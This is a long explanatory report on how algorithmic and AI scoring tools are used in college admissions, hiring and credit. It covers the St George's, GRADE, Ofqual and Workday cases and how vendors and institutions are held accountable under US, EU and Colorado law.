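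Consulting firms sell this kind of modelling along with advice on prices and financial aid. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Republicans Demand Information From Firms That Help Set College Prices* (2025), the firm EAB advertises using up to 200 variables to set an admitted student's price, and draws on data from more than 350 clients and 1.5 billion "student interactions". Its rival Ruffalo Noel Levitz has more than 1,900 clients. Such data can show who enrolled after which offer, the information required to train a yield model.

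To fill 60 places, a college must make 300 offers if each applicant has a 20% chance of accepting, but only 100 if each has a 60% chance. Making fewer offers lowers its admission rate, so it looks more selective. A college can use predictions of these chances just to decide how many offers to send, without judging applicants by them. But if it also uses them to choose between applicants, eagerness to attend becomes a criterion, and so, indirectly, does having no better offer or being able to pay.

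These models have no clear official limit comparable to Virginia Tech's promise about essays. Georgia Nugent, who has led two colleges, told reporters that her institutions rejected algorithmic suggestions that conflicted with their values. In October 2025 the chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees demanded information from both firms and warned that colleges sharing a pricing algorithm were probably breaking antitrust law. MLex's *US lawmakers query College Board over enrollment management software* (2025) reports that they also raised the possibility of coordinated admission practices in their letter to the College Board, which runs the SAT. But antitrust law is aimed at collusion, and a college that favoured likely acceptors on its own would not be colluding.

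### How well do essay scores work?

*Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of AI on the personal qualities colleges look for. The researchers had 309,594 American college applications, each with a 150-word essay about a job or an activity. Research assistants and admissions officers read 3,131 essays and marked whether each showed seven qualities, such as leadership, perseverance or "prosocial purpose", meaning a wish to help others. The researchers then trained a separate language model for each quality and each type of rater.

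The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with the research assistants' ratings and 0.62 with the officers' (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). On essays that two officers had rated, the officers' ratings correlated much less with each other (0.28 on average) than with the models' scores (0.60). This is possible because a model trained on many ratings averages out each officer's quirks.

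The officers' agreement on "goal pursuit" was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 means chance. A model can turn such ratings into a very consistent score, but the consistency hides how little the officers agreed about what they were looking for. It does not show that the model understands perseverance better than they do.

The models did well on fairness between groups. They matched human ratings about equally well for men and women, and where accuracy differed between demographic groups, it was higher for the disadvantaged group about half the time. Average scores differed far less between groups than standardised test scores did, though women scored higher on prosocial purpose, as they had in the human ratings.

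The seven scores based on officers' ratings predicted graduation only weakly. About 78% of the students graduated within six years. Given one random graduate and one random non-graduate, the scores would rank the graduate higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model trained directly on graduation reached 63%. If a college switched to that target, some of the extra accuracy could come from signs of family background. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* analysed 60,000 applications and found that essays contain a good deal of information about wealth.

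In CU Boulder's *Should AI read your college essay?*, Sidney D'Mello, one of the researchers, said such tools should never replace admissions officers and that no college was using the team's tool. His co-author Louis Hickman now leads the research behind Virginia Tech's reader, according to the university's *FAQs*. The published results don't cover that newer model, so they can't show how accurate it is.

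*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compared 18 general-purpose language models with human raters on 1,000 essays, without first training the models on rated examples. The models bunched their scores in the middle. Essays that people gave the top score of 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays that people gave a 1 got 2.15. The median model was at least two points off on 9% of essays. The models tended to make these large errors on the same essays, and on 36 essays at least two-thirds of the models were that far off. Applying to colleges that used different models would do little to protect an applicant who wrote one of those essays from a large scoring error.

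Applicants now use AI to write their essays, too. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The programme banned AI writing, yet in 2025 a commercial detector flagged 56% of applicants as having submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI. Essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. UNC's engine scores similar qualities, so its scores may now reflect chatbot use as much as writing ability.

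Isley and colleagues also found that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points, after they accounted for roughly 400 other facts about applicants. The office ran no detection software and had no system for punishing violations, but officers seem to have marked down essays that sounded artificial to them. In an experiment, about a third of the essays they placed on the "AI" side of the scale were human-written according to the detector. Half the essays in the experiment were AI-written by design, so that rate won't hold everywhere. Still, sounding like a machine had apparently become a criterion, which officers applied with a substantial error rate and no applicant could have contested. The programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results.

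### St George's: copying the selectors

The classic case of a program reproducing human prejudice comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s, staff there read every application form and rejected about three-quarters of applicants without an interview. Geoffrey Franglen, who worked on admissions, wanted to save time and make the process more consistent. He studied how his colleagues chose and wrote a program to do the same, adjusting it until its choices agreed with theirs 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was screening all the initial applications.

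The form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's name and place of birth. A non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by three on average. In 1986 two doctors on the staff, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported this to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race-discrimination law. Its formal inquiry, published in 1988, found that the school had discriminated unlawfully. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or ethnic origin.

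Franglen measured success by agreement with selectors who were themselves discriminating, so copying their prejudice more closely would have looked like progress.

St George's nevertheless admitted a larger share of ethnic-minority students than most London medical schools. Selectors at other schools may have been worse, but they had not written down their penalties as numbers that an investigator could read. The case supports Kim and Eisler's argument that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to prove. It helped that Franglen had set the weights by hand, in a program short enough for outsiders to follow, and that two insiders were willing to complain.

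### GRADE: a second look for some

In about 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a program called GRADE to help select graduate students. *Proactive and reactive engagement of artificial intelligence methods for education*, a review of the field, explains that GRADE used logistic regression on past admissions records to estimate an applicant's chance of getting in. The weighted facts about the applicant, such as grades, test scores and previous university, add up to a total z, which the method converts into a probability:

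chance of admission = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with a total of 0 has a 50% chance of admission. If her previous university has a weight of −0.5, her chance drops to 38%. That weight doesn't directly measure whether graduates of that university do well in the programme, because the target was the committee's past decisions. Another system in the same review, by Zhao and colleagues, also used students' later performance on their course. Later performance is a more defensible target, though it is available only for people a university admitted.

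Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, who built GRADE, reported that its estimates also depended on words in recommendation letters. "Best" and "research" raised an applicant's estimate, while "good" and "class" lowered it. The department used the scores to decide how closely to review each file. A single reviewer could quickly check predictions made with high confidence, and uncertain cases got a full review. This cut full reviews by 71%.

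As the department said in its defence, GRADE never admitted or rejected anyone, and a person looked at every file. But an applicant with a low estimate was still at a disadvantage, because her reviewer saw a prediction of rejection and had less reason to spend an hour looking for grounds to overturn it. If the committee had undervalued her type of background in the past, she was also less likely to get the full review that might have corrected the mistake.

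Criticism of GRADE spread on social media in late 2020. The department replied that it had already stopped using the software because it had become too hard to maintain. It did not concede that the criteria were unfair, and no public inquiry examined whether they were.

### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Most university offers to English school-leavers are conditional on exam grades, so the grades act as admissions scores even though universities don't calculate them. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the national spread of grades close to earlier years'.

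Teachers sent in a predicted grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils in order. Teachers' predictions were generous overall, and Ofqual feared that some schools would be much more generous than others. For most classes it therefore used the rankings but not the predicted grades. It calculated the share of a school's pupils who would get each grade in a subject as

P = C + r(q − p)

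where

- C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the subject in recent years, usually the last three.
- q is the share expected to get it in 2020, judging by how pupils nationally with similar earlier exam results had done.
- p is the same expectation for the school's pupils in the earlier years.
- r is the proportion of the 2020 class whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

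Suppose a class of 25 is stronger than its predecessors. Ofqual has earlier results for 80% of the pupils, and those results suggest that the share of As will be five percentage points higher than before and the share of Ds five points lower.

| Grade | School's past results | Adjustment | Share in 2020 | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| A | 8% | +4 points | 12% | 3 |
| B | 32% | 0 | 32% | 8 |
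| C | 40% | 0 | 40% | 10 |
| D | 20% | −4 points | 16% | 4 |

The three pupils at the top of the teacher's ranking get an A, the next eight a B, and so on, apart from final adjustments to fit national totals. The best pupil can't get an A*, because nobody at the school had one before and the adjustments add none. The bottom four get a D even if their teacher expected them each to get a C.

The method is unreliable for small classes. One good pupil in a class of three raises the share of As from 0% to 33%, so earlier years' results are a poor guide. Ofqual therefore used teachers' grades alone for classes of about five or fewer, blended them with the model's results for classes of up to about 15, and used only the model for larger classes. This was statistically reasonable, but private schools had more small classes, so their pupils benefited more often from generous teacher grades. The share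 of A and A* grades at A-level, the exams that most university offers depend on, rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 at comprehensive schools, which take pupils of all abilities.

Pupils got their A-level results on 13 August. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers had predicted, and some pupils lost university places as a result. They protested outside the Department for Education and threatened legal action. The government first promised appeals based on mock exams, but Ofqual withdrew the rules for these on the same day it published them. On 17 August Ofqual and Williamson abandoned the model. Each pupil received the teacher's grade, or the model's if it was higher, and the share of A and A* grades rose from about 28% to 38%. By then many popular courses had filled their places.

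Ofqual had largely achieved the target it was given, a stable national distribution of grades. But a model can meet that target and still give thousands of pupils the wrong grade. The most damaging complaint came from the many people who thought it wrong to limit a pupil's grade by the results of older pupils at the same school, however well those results predicted it.

### Who answered in each case

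St George's wrote and used the program itself, so there was no vendor to blame. The Commission could demand an explanation, judge it against the law and publish a finding. This came close to full accountability in Bovens's sense, but only after the program had screened applicants for several years. Rejected applicants couldn't have started the process, because none of them knew about the penalties.

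The Texas department had also built its own tool, but it faced only informal critics and chose which of their questions to answer. Its explanation about maintenance did not address whether the committee's past preferences were a proper basis for sorting new applicants.

Responsibility in England was spread much more widely. Williamson had set the aim, Ofqual had designed the model, teachers had supplied the rankings and universities had acted on the grades. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the model had worked much as its designers intended. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned, and the government removed the education department's most senior civil servant, but Williamson kept his job for another year. In September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told members of Parliament that it had been a mistake to think the public would ever accept the approach.

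The English model lasted four days after results came out, while the program at St George's ran for years. One reason is that pupils in England could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, and hundreds of thousands of grades were lower than predicted on the same morning. Rejected applicants to St George's or Texas got an ordinary refusal, with nothing to compare it with. Political pressure was also a crude remedy, because it replaced Ofqual's criterion with the judgement of individual teachers, whose standards nobody had checked against one another.

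### Scrutiny in autumn 2026

American colleges now face more questions about their admissions tools, though mostly from bodies that are still gathering basic facts. On 7 September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to find out how colleges use AI in admissions and scholarship decisions and how common this is. The committee also asked how colleges check that results are accurate and impartial, and how they deal with applicants who use AI. In its letter, the committee noted that some colleges have publicly described AI as only a supplement to human review, but that other reports suggest some use it for final decisions or are considering doing so.

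*House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Tim Walberg, the committee's chairman, said he hoped the answers would help determine whether Congress should act. The GAO can report its findings, but it can't order a college to change a criterion. Colleges may also unintentionally misdescribe their own practice, as many British employers apparently did when the ICO asked them about automated hiring.

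Later that month, the advocacy group Student Defense reported that protections for students had not kept pace with colleges' use of AI, including in admissions (Sanchez, 2026, *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI*). In November, *With little oversight, colleges are using AI to handle admissions work* (Carapezza, 2026), from the Boston public broadcaster GBH, reached a similar conclusion and raised concerns about privacy, transparency and equity when AI sorts and evaluates applicants. Some colleges defended using AI as a way to streamline their work. The profession's own guidance is general. In 2025, the National Association for College Admission Counseling added a section to its ethics guide that urges colleges to use AI in line with values such as transparency and fairness.

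The Justice Department has more power than any of these bodies, because it can sue universities for race discrimination and put their federal funding at risk under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Harmeet Dhillon, who had just resigned as head of its civil rights division, said in November that staff were themselves exploring AI to analyse the admissions data that dozens of universities now send in every quarter. Statisticians have traditionally done this analysis. The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026) reports that she named no tools and did not explain how the department would use them.

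An AI system could help investigators search far more files than they could read, but it would need a criterion for what counts as a suspicious pattern. Suppose a university admits 12% of one group and 8% of another with the same test scores. The gap might reflect race, or it might reflect essays, intended subjects or a preference for local applicants, and the result depends on which of these the analysis takes into account. If the university disputed those choices, investigators would have to explain them to the university, and to a judge if the case reached court.

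## Does the vendor or the institution answer for the score?

St George's did not use a vendor, but many employers, lenders and universities buy or rent their tools. When someone challenges a criterion, the vendor and the institution can each fairly argue that the other should answer the question.

### What each side says

A vendor says it supplies software and makes no decisions. Its customer writes the job description, chooses which features to use, sets the cut-off and sends the rejections. A company with thousands of customers can't know what each one needs in an employee, and it would be strange to make a software firm defend a hospital's idea of a good nurse.

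An institution says that it doesn't know the tool's weights, that its contract may not entitle it to ask for them, and that it sees only its own applicants' results. A small employer with one person in human resources could not test a model even if the vendor handed it over.

Both arguments are true of part of the score. Pymetrics chose the games, for instance, and its clients chose the example employees. But an employer that can't inspect a tool can still ask what it predicts and decline to buy it. And a vendor that advertises better hires can't credibly claim that its software has no influence on who gets hired.

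Courts and legislators have tried four ways of assigning responsibility for the score. They treat the vendor as the employer's agent, treat the score itself as the decision, give each company its own duties, or divide liability by fault.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday but none of the employers he had applied to. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

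American law against job discrimination binds employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. Judge Rita Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. But the statutes define an "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Lin held that a company can be such an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, whether the company does the work with people or with software.

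Lin also described vendors that would not be liable. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is the employer's agent. On the facts Mobley alleges, Workday's tools do more than apply "in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". A vendor therefore answers for criteria that its software contributes, but not for a rule that the employer typed in. The employer can be liable in both cases, because it keeps its duties even when it delegates them.

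Her main concern was that otherwise nobody might be liable. At the hearing she asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, without telling the employers who use it. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, the applicants would have no one to sue for it.

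The ruling stretches the idea of an agent somewhat. An agent in ordinary law acts under someone else's control, but Lin relied partly on the allegation that Workday's customers do not control its tools tightly. She drew instead on decisions about delegated functions. In one, an outside administrator was liable for calculating pensions from tables that favoured men. Those decisions came from appeals courts in other parts of the country, so the appeals court above Lin could still disagree. She was also deciding only whether the case could proceed, so she took Mobley's allegations as true. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and let his disparate impact claims continue.

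### From one applicant to thousands

The federal age-discrimination statute lets people opt in to a group case, called a collective action. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, so the proposed group had no members. Lin pointed to Workday's description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She held that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. The "strong match" labels on the insurer's top 40 applicants would be similar.

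Lin didn't think it mattered at this point that employers weigh such grades differently, because everyone in the group had allegedly had to compete on unequal terms. For this preliminary order, the plaintiffs needed little more than a plausible allegation of a common policy, and the order only allowed them to send out notices. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, in July 2025 she extended the group to people scored by AI features from HiredScore, a company that Workday had acquired. She postponed considering Workday's argument that these were separate products with different algorithms.

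The plaintiffs won most of the rulings on their claims in 2026. HR Dive (2026) reports that on 6 March Judge Lin allowed job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute, although two federal appeals courts have held that they cannot. In July, according to Law360, she refused to let Workday appeal that question immediately. The appeals court could still reject the age claim at the end of the case.

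In June, Lin let claims under California's employment law go ahead. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she rejected this argument based on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct. An applicant does not have to prove a case against the employer first. Lin also applied California law to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its California headquarters. HR Dive reports that Workday did not challenge that description.

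The same ruling revived a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma. She alleges that the tools detect medical leave, gaps in employment and other patterns common among people with such conditions. Her allegation is unproven, but it resembles the graduate's complaint about her eight-month gap.

Under California's regulations, a software vendor could already be an employer's agent. Rules from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, define an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, in a function that employers traditionally perform. The rules list screening applicants, including with an automated system, among these functions, and they treat an agent as an employer. They also require employers to keep data from these systems for at least four years. A plaintiff in California no longer has to persuade a judge that screening by software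 can make a vendor an agent, but she must still show that the vendor she is suing did the screening. The rules cover only employment, and the federal ruling also depends on the wording of employment statutes, so neither settles who is accountable when a vendor scores essays for a university.

### Who has the evidence?

The plaintiffs can sue Workday but have not obtained all the evidence they want. In May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled that Workday could withhold its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not lose this protection by mentioning the tests in a published "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler did order Workday to produce reports about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools as its customers.

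Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to demand the data from them. Yet some of the outside organisations the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to get the data from Workday. The problem of many hands thus applies to the records as well as the decisions. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, advise companies to put bias testing under the direction of lawyers so that it stays confidential. This is sensible advice for a defendant, but following it will make it harder for outsiders to learn what the tests found.

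Employers shouldn't take much comfort from Workday being the only defendant. In *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, a consultant's commentary for employers in New Zealand, Strydom (2026) concludes that employers need to be able to show which AI features they turned on, what criteria they set and why. An employer that kept the vendor's default settings may find it hard to explain why it used those criteria.

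### The filings of November 2026

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them run the case as a class action. They say the tools put Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities at a disadvantage. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that the plaintiffs also cite a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers.

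Workday replied on 10 November, opposing the class action in one filing and asking Lin in another to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge separately for each job whether Workday had acted as an agent. The three features in dispute came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on.

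Workday also argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If this account of the expert's work is accurate, it is a serious problem for the age claim. But an applicant can't tell from a rejection email whether an AI feature was on, so the shortage of proof so far is weak evidence of how often the tools scored people.

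Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, on the plaintiffs' figures, there was about one offer for every 13 applications in 2024. Most applicants would therefore expect mainly rejections from both groups, even if the features were biased. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants fail with the features on and with them off. Workday's argument still exposes a gap in the original complaint, because a hundred rejections can't show by themselves that software caused any of them.

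These are one side's arguments, and no court has found that the tools discriminate. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she sides with Workday, her view that a vendor can be an agent would still stand. But applicants would have to prove their cases separately, and few people could afford to do that over one job.

### The score as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the decision rather than the relationship between the companies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.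 Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person is still entitled to human intervention and can give their own view and contest the result.

The article is easy to apply to a bank that scores and refuses its own customers, but harder to apply when one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. The scorer can say it made no decision, and the lender can say its decision was not solely automated.

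The EU's Court of Justice faced this problem in case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA about the data it held on her, it gave her her score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions. She complained to the data-protection authority, which took no action, and then went to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice what Article 22 meant.

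The Court reasoned that "decision" is a broad term, which can include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The calculation was automated, and the score itself had a significant effect because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court concluded that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

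The Court, like Lin seven months later, worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank about the logic of the score, which the bank generally doesn't know. The bureau knows it, but wouldn't owe her the special explanation the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The ruling puts the duty on the company that has the information, and a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, addresses what the explanation must contain.

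Oddly, the bureau's duties under this test depend on what its customers do. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everybody below a fixed cut-off, while the other asks an experienced loan officer to reconsider each case and often approves people with low scores. SCHUFA has made a decision about the first bank's applicant but perhaps not about the second's, and it may not know how either bank works. A bank could also try to avoid the rule by adding an employee who almost always follows the score. The words "draws strongly" ought to cover that arrangement, but somebody would have to find out how often the employee departs from the score.

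How far the ruling applies to hiring is also uncertain. Article 22 binds a "controller", the party that determines why and how to use personal data. SCHUFA keeps its own database and sells scores from it, so it is clearly a controller. A hiring vendor that handles only one employer's applicants, on that employer's instructions, would be a "processor" with lighter duties, and the employer would answer for the score. A vendor that reuses applicants' results for other clients or for its own purposes would look more like SCHUFA.

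In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would state when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would make the contract exception much easier for lenders and employers to use. The change would not obviously affect the ruling on who makes the decision. It remains a proposal, separate from the AI Act amendment that took effect in 2026.

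### Separate duties for provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act assigns separate duties to the vendor (the "provider") and the institution using the system (the "deployer"). These duties apply to systems the Act lists as high-risk, including software for selecting job applicants, assessing individuals' creditworthiness and deciding who gets into a school or university.

The provider must manage the system's risks, examine its training data for possible bias, design it so that people can oversee it, and check that it complies with the Act before putting it on the market. It must also write technical documentation that describes what the system is designed to optimise for, the relevance of its parameters and the reasons for the key design choices. CarCorp would have had to record why it chose a credit score of 500. The documentation is for the authorities, and applicants have no right to read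 it.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system, but most private employers don't have to.

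A bank that buys a score is a deployer, but one that builds its own model is also a provider. So is a university that trains its own essay reader, as Virginia Tech did. An employer can also become a provider, probably without realizing it, by using a general-purpose chatbot not sold for recruitment to rank CVs. This gives the system a new, high-risk purpose, and the Act can then treat the employer as the provider.

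Dividing duties this way has a weakness, because authorities will judge the deployer by instructions that the provider writes. A vendor could advise customers to read every application in full, knowing that they buy the tool to avoid doing so. The insurer that opened only 40 files would then be in breach, while the vendor's paperwork would look perfect. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the provider to consider misuse that it can reasonably foresee and to follow how the system performs after the sale.

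None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in these fields. Even then, they will generally cover a tool already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. Authorities will be able to fine a company that breaks the main duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act gives a refused applicant a way to complain but no right to compensation, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on civil liability for AI.

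### Liability according to fault

Colorado's legislature first took an approach closer to Europe's. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the act to the end of June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Before it took effect, the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which removed the provisions that xAI had challenged.

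The new act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the general duty of care. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including decisions on jobs, loans and education. Developers must give deployers information about how a tool works and its limits. Deployers must disclose their use of a tool to the people affected. If a decision is unfavourable, they must explain it and offer human review, as the act defines it. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so an applicant can't sue under the act itself. The attorney general's rules will partly determine what the duties require in practice.

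An applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law, and in those cases the act divides liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. Suppose a court awards her $100,000. It finds the vendor 70% at fault because its model learned to penalise gaps in CVs, and the employer 30% at fault because it ignored complaints about the ranking. The vendor's share is $70,000 and the employer's is $30,000.

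This gives both companies a reason to correct their own part, and it seems fairer than making whichever one the applicant sues pay for everything. But someone has to prove who introduced the criterion, which the problem of many hands makes difficult. If each company owes only its own share, the applicant also bears the risk that one of them can't pay. If the vendor were bankrupt, she would collect $30,000.

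Contracts can undo the division, so the company that a court holds liable may not be the one that pays. A vendor with enough bargaining power may require its customers to indemnify it, which means covering its losses from any claim that arises from using its tool. In the example, the employer would then pay the full $100,000, and the vendor would have little financial reason to look for the penalty on gaps. A large employer might instead require a small vendor to cover the employer's losses. Colorado's act voids some of these terms, so that a company can't simply pass on the cost of its own discrimination.

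### One refusal under four laws

Suppose the insurer that rejected the graduate had offices in California, Germany and Colorado, and used the same ranking model in each. The model had learned from past hires to give lower scores to CVs with gaps, and nobody opened her file.

| Law | Who answers for the penalty on gaps | What somebody must establish |
|---|---|---|
| California's employment law | The vendor as an agent, and the insurer | The ranking puts a protected group, such as women, at a disadvantage |
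| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably the insurer, and the vendor if it is also a controller | The ranking in effect decided her refusal |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Each company for its own duties | The vendor's design or documentation, or the insurer's oversight, fell short |
| Colorado law, from January 2027 | Both, in proportion to fault | Unlawful discrimination, and each company's share in it |

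The graduate would have the best chance of getting money in California or Colorado, but only if she could show that the penalty fell more heavily on a group the law protects. She might succeed, because women take more career breaks to look after relatives, but she would need figures for the whole pool of applicants. In Germany she could argue that the ranking had decided the matter, since nobody opened her file, and ask for a person to reconsider it. She would not have to prove anything about women in general. Under the AI Act she could complain to an authority, which could demand documents that she could not obtain herself.

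The results would change if the penalty came from the insurer, for example if a manager had typed in a rule to reject anyone with a gap of more than six months. The vendor would resemble the spreadsheet maker in Lin's example and would probably not be an agent for that refusal. In Germany, the insurer would plainly have made the automated decision. The AI Act might not apply, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. In Colorado, the insurer would probably bear most or all of the fault.

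The graduate would get the same refusal email in both versions. She would have to decide whom to sue, and under which law, before she could learn whether the six-month rule existed.

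## By what standard can a regulator or court reject a criterion?

An applicant who has found the right company to sue still has to show that its criterion is unlawful. In the United States, she can try to prove that the company meant to treat people like her worse. But few companies write that down, and a model may have learned a weight from old records without anyone intending it. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, she can start instead by showing that the criterion produces worse results for people like her. The doctrine has been part of American employment law since 1971, but since April 2025 the federal government has been trying to remove as much of it as possible.

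### From a diploma to a three-step test

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal ban on job discrimination, also bans practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless they relate to job performance. The Duke Power Company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with doing the job well, and both shut out Black applicants and employees at a higher rate. The company had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The lower courts still found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company.

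The Court later made such cases harder to win. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, *Wards Cove*, it held that an employer only had to offer evidence of a business reason, and that the workers then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A case now has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
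2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" for that position and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Suppose the graduate sues the insurer over its penalty for gaps in CVs. If the law banned only intentional discrimination, the insurer could answer that nobody had thought about women, and it would probably win. That answer is no defence under the three-step test. Once she has figures showing that the penalty falls more heavily on women, the insurer has to explain how spending eight months caring for a parent is relevant to being a good trainee. She could then propose an alternative, such as a form that asks for the reason for a gap.

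The insurer would be justifying its criterion to a court that can impose consequences, which is accountability in Bovens's sense. But it has to do so only if the penalty falls more heavily on men, on women, or on another group the law protects.

### What a ratio of 0.67 proves

For the first step, agencies and courts often begin with the four-fifths ratio. Suppose an employer selects 60 of 200 men and 20 of 100 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67. This is below 0.8, so the agencies would treat it as a sign of disparate impact.

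The ratio does not prove that the gap is more than luck. If the employer had drawn the 80 names by lottery, a gap of ten percentage points or more between men and women would still occur about 7% of the time. Four more women would have brought the ratio up to 0.8. With large numbers, an employer can pass even when a lottery would almost never produce the gap. For example, an employer that selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.9. Courts therefore also look at tests of statistical significance.

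The ratio also depends on whether it compares acceptances or refusals. A lender that approves 96% of one group and 92% of another has an acceptance ratio of 0.96, but it refuses the second group twice as often.

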